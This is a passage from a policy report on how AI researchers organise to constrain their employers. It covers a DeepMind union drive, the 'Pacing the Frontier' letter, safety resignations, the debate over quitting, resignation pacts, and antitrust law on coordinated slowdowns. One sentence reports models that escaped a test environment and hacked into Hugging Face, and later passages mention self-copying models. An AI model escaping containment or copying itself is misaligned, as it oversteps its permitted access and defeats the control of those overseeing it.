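A secret strike reduces the risk of dismissal, but it is hard to enforce. If managers can't tell who has stopped trying, the other strikers can't either, so members can claim to take part while working as hard as ever. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because managers who don't know why progress has slowed have no reason to concede anything. The union could announce the strike without naming the strikers, but managers would then start looking for them.

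No research strike had become public by early December, but one engineer had stopped work on her own. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stay away from work starting the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, and resigned in October. She also publicised a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026), and was later considering changes to existing contracts. Her resignation seems to have changed how staff may talk about the military contract, but not the contract itself, and the union drive lost a supporter inside the company.

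On 12 November the unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that about 1,200 would vote soon. Google holds that the union could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies employees work on. If that is right, the staff could win the ballot and still have no formal say over the issue that made many of them want a union.

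### Has activism grown or weakened?

The best count of worker actions suggests that activism weakened after 2020. Abdalla searched American newspapers for political actions by employees of Google and Microsoft, including resignations, leaks, petitions and lawsuits, and identified 153 from 11,859 articles published up to March 2025. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined at both companies.

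Most of the actions were unrelated to weapons. Pay, benefits and employment status were the subject of 43, and only 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war. Pro-Palestinian actions were more than twice as common as other anti-war actions, so there were at most seven of the latter.

Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may simply have reported fewer protests after 2020. The count also gives a petition with thousands of signers the same weight as one person's resignation, and it ends before the events of 2026.

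The size of the petitions also suggests a decline. The 4,000 people who signed against Maven equaled nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, which then had about 85,000 employees. Nearly 1,000 Google employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", or roughly 0.5% of the parent company's workforce of about 190,000 at the time. But some people who agreed with the 2026 letter may have stayed silent because they remembered the 2024 dismissals.

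Many technology workers also have less bargaining power than they did in 2018. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, Bansal (2026) reports that companies have laid off close to 400,000 technology workers since 2025. The labour researcher Emily Mazo told Bansal that workers feel much more precarious than five or ten years ago, and that union membership in the industry is just under 6%.

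Researchers at frontier companies are in a stronger position. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources staff worry about people leaving. So the workers with the most power to stop military AI work may have kept most of that power, but lost the support of colleagues who once felt secure enough to protest alongside them. The union drive might make up for some of that loss, because a recognised union lasts longer than a petition and can protect people who would be afraid to sign one.

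### When the work stops and when it moves

KAIST yielded to protect its reputation, and Google could give up Maven in 2018 because it made nearly all its money from other business. Neither case shows that refusal could have kept the technology from an army, since Hanwha still had its own engineers and the Pentagon found another contractor.

A government with several suppliers needs only one to agree, so its chances improve with each company it can ask. If seven companies each had a 70% chance of refusing, independently of one another, all seven would refuse only about 8% of the time. Even at 90% each, at least one would accept about 52% of the time. Google and OpenAI staff were right to organise across companies, but they would also have needed SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and the rest. The physicists who refused Strategic Defense Initiative money in the 1980s had the same problem with industrial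 laboratories.

Refusal can still cause delay when a customer already depends on the product. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it couldn't switch immediately. A company therefore has more power to disrupt military work after the military has built systems around its model than before they sign a contract. The military has learned this too, and one way it can protect itself is to insist on "any lawful use" terms from the start.

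Companies tend to keep concessions until doing so hurts their business. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an ethics board would oversee any human-level AI the company built. DeepMind's founders had turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much to get such terms. Lovely recounts that the ethics board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed. The ban on military use lasted about a decade. The written agreement held up somewhat better than the 2018 pledge, but it failed once the people entitled to insist on it stopped doing so.

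Anthropic still had its two limits in place in late 2026, after less than a year of serious pressure. It has already kept them despite a larger penalty than any Google faced over Maven.

### The case against refusing

Hassabis defended the 2025 policy change by citing geopolitical uncertainty. He said people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would prevail, and that AI companies therefore needed to work with governments. If engineers in democracies refuse military work while authoritarian states continue it, the refusals could weaken those democracies without making the world safer.

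This is a serious argument for helping with defence in general, but it doesn't apply equally to all the limits that Anthropic and the letter's signers wanted. Mass surveillance of Americans would do little to deter a foreign army, though autonomous weapons might. Anthropic's objection to those weapons was narrower. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely, so it could change its position as the technology improves.

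Another objection is that decisions about military work should rest with the government, which voters choose and can remove, rather than with Amodei or DeepMind's staff, whom nobody elected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Commanders also need to know in advance what a model they rely on will refuse to do. In the September ruling, the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

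But a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract hasn't overruled anyone. The government can reject the terms and buy from someone else, as it did. Altman's objection is stronger against a company whose product the military can't replace, because that company could effectively set policy by refusing.

The objection that refusal endangers the country conflicts with the objection that refusal is pointless. Anthropic's refusal does the United States little harm if OpenAI and Google can readily replace the company. If they can't, the refusal has real power, and people have good reason to ask who gave Anthropic that power. The individual right to refuse that DeepMind's staff want largely avoids this democratic objection, because an employee could step aside without deciding what the government may buy. For the same reason, the right would probably stop very little work unless a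 large share of the people with rare skills used it at once.

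## Researchers inside AI companies and the pace of development

DeepMind's staff objected to what certain customers might do with Google's models. Other researchers at frontier companies think building more capable models this quickly is dangerous, whoever the customers are. Since 2024 they have written open letters, lobbied their managers and occasionally resigned publicly.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Until May 2024,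 departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

The thirteen had identified an obstacle to any norm about dangerous training runs, which is that researchers elsewhere can't object to a run they never hear about. They did not ask anyone to slow down.

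### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people could understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work deliberately.

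The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one, with a third party able to check that every company complies.

The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in the count Willison later quoted. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, which was based on LinkedIn headcounts.

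| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list includes a recruiter and several salespeople at Anthropic, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. The average share for the three companies was 4%, but it was probably much higher among senior researchers, because Mowshowitz found the best-known people heavily over-represented. Staff of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were missing from the list.

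Executives supported the letter too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Almost two months earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

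This support makes the request more likely to succeed in Washington, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence of what employees would do against their employers' wishes, since an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with their employer. Nearly a quarter of the early signers still withheld their names, which suggests that some feared a reaction from managers, future employers or the public.

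Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the letter far too soft. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future, but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes. He also objected that the terms "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and argued that neither would do much to contain a machine that improves itself.

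Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the signatures justified the vagueness. The signers' comments support him, since a text that committed them to a particular halt would have lost some of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine urgently needing a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, signed despite being against stopping. The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which names two non-profits that helped organise the statement, also remarked on how much the signers disagreed.

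The 2026 letter was a petition to the state, not a moratorium. In 1974, Berg and colleagues named two types of experiment and stopped doing them. The 2026 signers named no type of training run, no date and no condition for halting. The letter can't be enforced because it binds nobody, and all the signers could keep working without breaking a promise. They probably benefited most from learning how many colleagues at rival companies shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing and added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

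### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September, one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving the industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

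Coxon thought the companies' safety research was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He believed that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views five days after the resignation, 28 times as many as the researcher Jan Leike drew when he left OpenAI in 2024.

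Several colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Amodei also agreed with Coxon on most points, as paddo reported, but his published plan was for Anthropic to keep building.

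Persuasion could achieve little more, because Coxon, his colleagues and his chief executive already largely agreed on the hazard. Anthropic carried on because its leaders did not think that stopping unilaterally would help. Losing Coxon also barely reduced Anthropic's workforce, since he was one of more than 5,000 employees.

Some earlier departures may have sped up the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and in 2021 started the company that is now its chief rival. Leike also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. When safety-minded researchers move between frontier companies, they put pressure on the company they leave but strengthen the one they join, so the field as a whole loses no researchers. Coxon avoided this by leaving the industry. His departure also gave politicians something to cite. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development,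 though Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards.

### Influence and dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers who stayed at OpenAI seem to have changed some of its politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

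OpenAI instead attributed its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash against AI and a run of safety incidents. The researchers probably deserve more credit for the cancelled donation, which they had criticised directly, than for the bills. None of these concessions required OpenAI to train a model more slowly.

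In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

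Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. A company with dangerous models has secrets worth protecting, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But the dismissals can deter colleagues even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because those who haven't seen the evidence have to guess how much contact with an evaluator is safe. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, outsiders will find it harder to see breaches of any safety norm inside OpenAI.

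Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as had Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind over its military contract. Including Coxon, at least three of the well over a thousand signers had left their companies by the end of October.

### The statement against Anthropic

In November, critics tried to damage a frontier company's reputation directly with a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

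Anthropic was a sensible target for this kind of sanction. It has long presented itself to recruits and the public as the careful company, so it has more to lose from the accusation than a rival that never made that claim. The statement came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

Investors seem not to have minded. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering, the most any company has raised in one, and that the shares rose 17% that day. They fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that they were about 45% above it by 4 December. The share price was never a good test, because shareholders may like a company that races. Anthropic could be hurt by the opinion of the researchers it wants to hire and keep, but there are no figures yet on whether fewer are applying or more are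 leaving. The signers, who included the psychologist Steven Pinker as well as AI researchers, also didn't say they would refuse to work with Anthropic or hire from it. The 2018 KAIST boycott had far fewer signers, but they threatened to stop collaborating with KAIST.

### Should a worried researcher quit?

By autumn, the people most afraid of AI were arguing with each other about resignations like Coxon's. The blogger Scott Alexander named one side SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in his essay *Against SURA*. He defined it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if others will keep racing, that their safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

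The first argument for quitting is that, by ordinary moral standards, someone who thinks a product may kill everyone needs a very good reason to help make it, and "somebody else would do it" is generally considered a poor excuse. Each good researcher who leaves also slows the work a little, and an insider who gives up a fortune to warn people is more believable than a campaigner.

Alexander also wants a global pause, and calls it Plan A. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarised his argument against SURA, which goes roughly like this:

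1. A global pause would be best but probably won't happen.
2. Much of humanity's chance therefore lies in Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.
3. If careful companies stop and careful people quit, Plan C fails, because the least careful will be in charge.
4. SURA makes sense only if Plan C is nearly hopeless, or racing is simply wrong, or racing uses up precious time, or resignations do a lot to bring about a pause.
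5. Worried people should therefore support a pause while also preparing for Plan C, which means keeping safety-minded people inside the companies.

Mowshowitz accepted that a pause might well fail and considered this Alexander's strongest point. How much it counts against quitting depends on how likely Plan C is to go well. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and things go well 95% of the time with a pause and 60% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 63.5%. If a mass exodus of careful people cut Plan C's chance from 60% to 50%, it would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 30% to keep the overall chance the same. But if Plan C had only a 10% chance of going well, an exodus that cut that chance by the same proportion, a sixth, would need to raise the chance of a pause only to about 12%. People who agree on the logic can therefore give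 opposite advice because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, defended the third step. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026) argues that safety takes time and money, which a company can spare only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker said his views were independent. Mowshowitz replied that Decker's argument holds for a complete withdrawal but not necessarily for each individual decision, since one more resignation doesn't give another company the lead and might make the remaining managers more careful.

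Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resume training if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but not its staff, so most of Plan C would survive a failed attempt.

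Irving also questioned whether companies would find it easier to promise "we will pause if you do". To keep that promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Stopping first is simpler, and it gives rivals something to observe. The weak point of his plan is deciding when to resume. If the company restarts after two months, rivals will learn to wait it out, and if it holds on for a year, it may lose the lead that was supposed to make the experiment feasible.

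Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubted that careful companies would use a lead as Alexander hopes. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argued that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for America to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that they will have room to do good later. He judged strategies by what would happen if everybody adopted them, a principle he had learned from Alexander's own essays. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, the race speeds up.

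Alexander answered that he had never preferred racing. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of his reply, in which he said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that they might fail to agree on one. This is a fair defence of his intentions, but it does little to address Buterin's worry. Plan C works only if companies slow down at the most lucrative moment in their history, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

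In his fourth step, Alexander doubted that resignations achieve much. Mowshowitz thought they obviously work. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that they can attract enormous attention, but it is much less clear whether attention brings a pause closer. Part of that attention comes from novelty, so the fiftieth resignation would probably reach far fewer people than the first.

The right advice may depend on the researcher's job. A pretraining researcher directly speeds up the work and loses little influence over safety by leaving. Someone who runs the tests that can delay a release might do more good by staying, at least while managers listen. SURA, as Alexander defined it, tells both to leave, but its argument is weaker for the second. Whichever side is right, the disagreement makes enforcement difficult, because a professional body can't punish people for working at Anthropic if half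 of its most worried members think working there is responsible.

### Unions and resignation pacts

Employees who quit alone also lose the ability to threaten to quit, so they might do better to bargain while they still have jobs. The forum post *what if ai safety employees unionised* starts with a familiar story, in which a researcher joins a company because of its safety promises and tells the boss that breaking them would be a reason to quit. The company breaks them, and the researcher finds that one person's threat changes nothing.

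A union would combine such threats, but the post gives reasons to doubt the idea. American unions can insist on bargaining over pay and conditions but not over business strategy, and the DeepMind union drive in Britain has run into a similar limit. Team leaders may not be allowed to join. Many researchers depend on work visas, and others hold unvested shares, which they lose if they leave before a set date. Commenters were more hopeful, noting that union contracts can protect vesting, limit dismissals and provide strike pay.

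A union would also represent its members, who may not want to slow down. In the older discussion *Unions for AI safety?*, one participant suggested that engineers might want to move as fast as their managers do, or faster, because they enjoy the work and own shares. Some had left Google because they found it too cautious. Another replied that unions have usually pushed for slower or safer work, and could not think of one that had pushed for speed. This may be less true of engineers whose shares gain value with every new model than of miners and nurses, who suffer from unsafe work themselves.

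As an alternative, the post proposes that employees promise to resign together if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party would keep the names secret, tell the company how many had signed, and perhaps rule on whether it had crossed a line. An encrypted system could even hide everything until enough people had joined, which would help those who are willing to resign only if a hundred others do too. The service Callisto works in a similar way, letting people report a sexual assault but contacting a lawyer only when several reports name the same person.

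Writing the red lines would be hard. If they are too minor, nobody will believe that people would give up millions of dollars over them, and if they are too extreme, the resignations may come too late to matter. The company would also look for ways to keep working without technically crossing the lines.

Secrecy protects signers from retaliation, but it also lets them change their minds when the line is crossed and stay in their jobs without anyone knowing they broke the pact. Managers who understand this will give less weight to the number of signers. The pact would be more credible if the names became public once a line was crossed, or if signers deposited money they would lose by staying. Either change would turn a shared intention into a norm the group can enforce on its members.

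The post also suggests that non-profits could hire people who resign, particularly those who need a visa, but replacing their lost wealth would be harder. If 100 researchers each gave up $3 million in unvested shares, a fund would need $300 million to compensate them. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, so compensating just one of them could use up the whole fund.

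### Is researchers' power near its peak?

Those packages show how badly companies want a few people. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Perhaps only a few dozen people in the world can do certain jobs at the frontier. By the replacement calculation used throughout this report, an employer that can't replace the people who refuse loses all of their labour.

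AI itself may replace the researchers. A commenter on the union post argued that if AI might automate its own research within nine months, researchers have less and less time before they lose their power. Lovely made a similar claim in the title of *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. By September, the share was over 90%, and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

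These numbers need some care because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, people still supervised that work, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

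Automation's effect on a strike depends on how human and AI work combine. Suppose 30% of researchers stop work and nobody replaces them. If human and AI output simply add together, a company where AI leads 26% of research loses about 22% of its output, and one where AI leads 90% loses 3%. But if every important experiment still needs a person's judgment, the strike can stall close to 30% of the work at either level of automation. Each remaining person also directs more machines than before, so losing one may do more damage. In this second case, researchers' power stays high or even grows until AI can supply the judgment too, and then falls very quickly.

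DeepMind's 88% fits the second picture better, but the rise in Anthropic's 26% suggests that the drop could come soon. Engineers who mainly write code have probably already passed their peak of power, because someone else can direct the same tools. The claim that power is near its peak seems about right for the few people who decide which experiments to run, though nobody can date the peak to within a year.

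If a group spends eighteen months recruiting signers for the pact and agreeing on red lines, the company could have automated the signers' work by the time the group finishes. Automation would also leave fewer people able to warn the public. Coxon could do so because he had worked on the models himself, and a company that trains its next model with ten people instead of a thousand has far fewer employees with that experience.

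## What the law lets practitioners enforce together

American law treats researchers who plan to resign together very differently from companies that agree to slow down, even if both fear the same thing. People can almost always join together to ask the government for limits. Competitors who agree on limits among themselves risk an antitrust suit. Employees who jointly refuse to do certain work have some protection, though much less when they act for the public than when they act for themselves.

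Lena's professional society, with its norm against training self-copying models outside a sealed test facility, could try all three routes.

### Asking the government for a rule

Antitrust law lets the society and several AI companies lobby Congress together to turn the norm into law, even if some of the companies mainly want to hurt the start-up that made Lena an offer. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would harm the trucking business. The main exception is for shams, such as a string of baseless lawsuits meant only to wear down a competitor.

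*Pacing the Frontier* was a petition to the government, so engineers and chief executives could almost certainly sign it together legally. That freedom covers only the request, so if the signers had also promised each other to hold back while Congress deliberated, a court would judge that promise separately.

### The engineers who pleaded safety

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without studying their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they consider only whether an agreement helps or harms competition.

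The leading Supreme Court decision on whether safety can justify a professional society's limits on competition is still *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price before a client had chosen an engineer, and required them to withdraw if the client insisted. The society argued that bidding wars would push engineers into cheap, inferior designs that could hurt people.

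It lost. The trial court hadn't examined whether competition made structures less safe, and the justices agreed that it didn't need to. They called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They reasoned that so many products can injure people, from cars to drugs, that an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing it. An industry that thinks competition is harming the public has to ask Congress for an exemption.

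The injunction also barred the society from publishing any opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. So a professional body that loses such a case can lose the right to state its norm as well as the power to enforce it.

Suppose four companies agree to hold back their next models for six months. Customers lose $1 billion in value, and the delay removes a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. On average, the delay avoids 1,000 deaths at $1 million each, which American safety regulators would consider cheap. A court that followed the 1978 decision would count the customers' loss but not the deaths avoided.

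The norm in Lena's society has better prospects, because it restricts how people run one kind of experiment and leaves them free to compete on everything else. The justices noted that courts had upheld safety-related marketing restrictions that didn't harm competition and were secondary to a real protective purpose. They also accepted that ethical rules can regulate competition without suppressing it, and two of them wanted to leave professions more room than the majority did. If the society expelled Lena for ignoring the sealed-facility rule, it would have a reasonable defence. A rule that no member may build a model more capable than last year's would be much closer to the engineers' ban.

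The decision leaves individuals and companies free to hold back on their own, which favours Geoffrey Irving's proposal that one company should pause without waiting for the others. A public offer to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, because a rival's acceptance could make it look like a contract.

### Trial lawyers and dentists

In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people for fees set by the city, stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The courts soon struggled, and the city raised the fees within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better defence for their clients, and that they were making a political point. The Court replied that the lawyers' immediate aim was still a higher price for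 their own work.

Congress has exempted employees' strikes from antitrust law, so factory workers who did the same would not have broken it. The exemption didn't cover the lawyers because they were self-employed. Freelance AI researchers who jointly refused a project until the client paid more could also be breaking antitrust law.

A boycott that brings its members no money is in a stronger legal position. In 1982 the Court protected black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to win equal rights. In 1990 it distinguished them from the lawyers, who stood to gain money from their boycott. The academics who boycotted KAIST, like the Mississippi residents, weren't asking for money.

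A state licence doesn't automatically exempt practitioners from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held six of the eight seats, sent dozens of letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates shares the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Someone outside the occupation must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them.

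If a state gave an AI licensing board control over self-copying models, and engineers from large companies held most of the seats, the board's order to Lena's start-up would need that kind of review. The review would make the board somewhat less independent, but it would also address the suspicion that established practitioners are using safety as a pretext to keep newcomers out.

### The suit over an AI slowdown

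Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

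On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Amodei thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

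The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as a sign that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent. They also cite the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Even a lawful petition can later be cited as evidence of an agreement.

The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for the engineers.

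The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they must describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough. Praising an essay isn't the same as promising to delay a model, and weeks of joint work could have been about testing or security. The alleged injury is also unusual. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, but Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, notes that they concede the effect hasn't yet appeared in products.

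If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to limit capabilities, safety will be a poor defence, and the law triples the damages. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 50 million subscribers for a year. The loss would be $600 million, which would be tripled to an award of $1.8 billion.

The case is at an early stage. When Levine updated the article on 3 October, no court had certified a class and the companies hadn't yet answered. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and a magistrate judge had set the first case conference for 23 December.

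### Whether the companies should get an exemption

Most antitrust specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all. At least one was open to an exemption, for fear that anything looser would be a slippery slope. The Chamber chose the panel and published no tally, so the replies are a better guide to the arguments than to the balance of expert opinion.

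Companies currently have little official advice. The agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that officials withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. By July the agencies were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can still describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But even an unfounded legal fear can stop useful cooperation, which is the concern behind Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration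 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

Lawfare suggested modelling a new law on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. This would suit an exchange of test results, such as telling a rival that a model tried to copy itself. It wouldn't cover a slowdown, because rivals would have to agree not to train their next models, which goes beyond sharing information. The waiver Amodei requested for "conversations" wouldn't cover a slowdown either.

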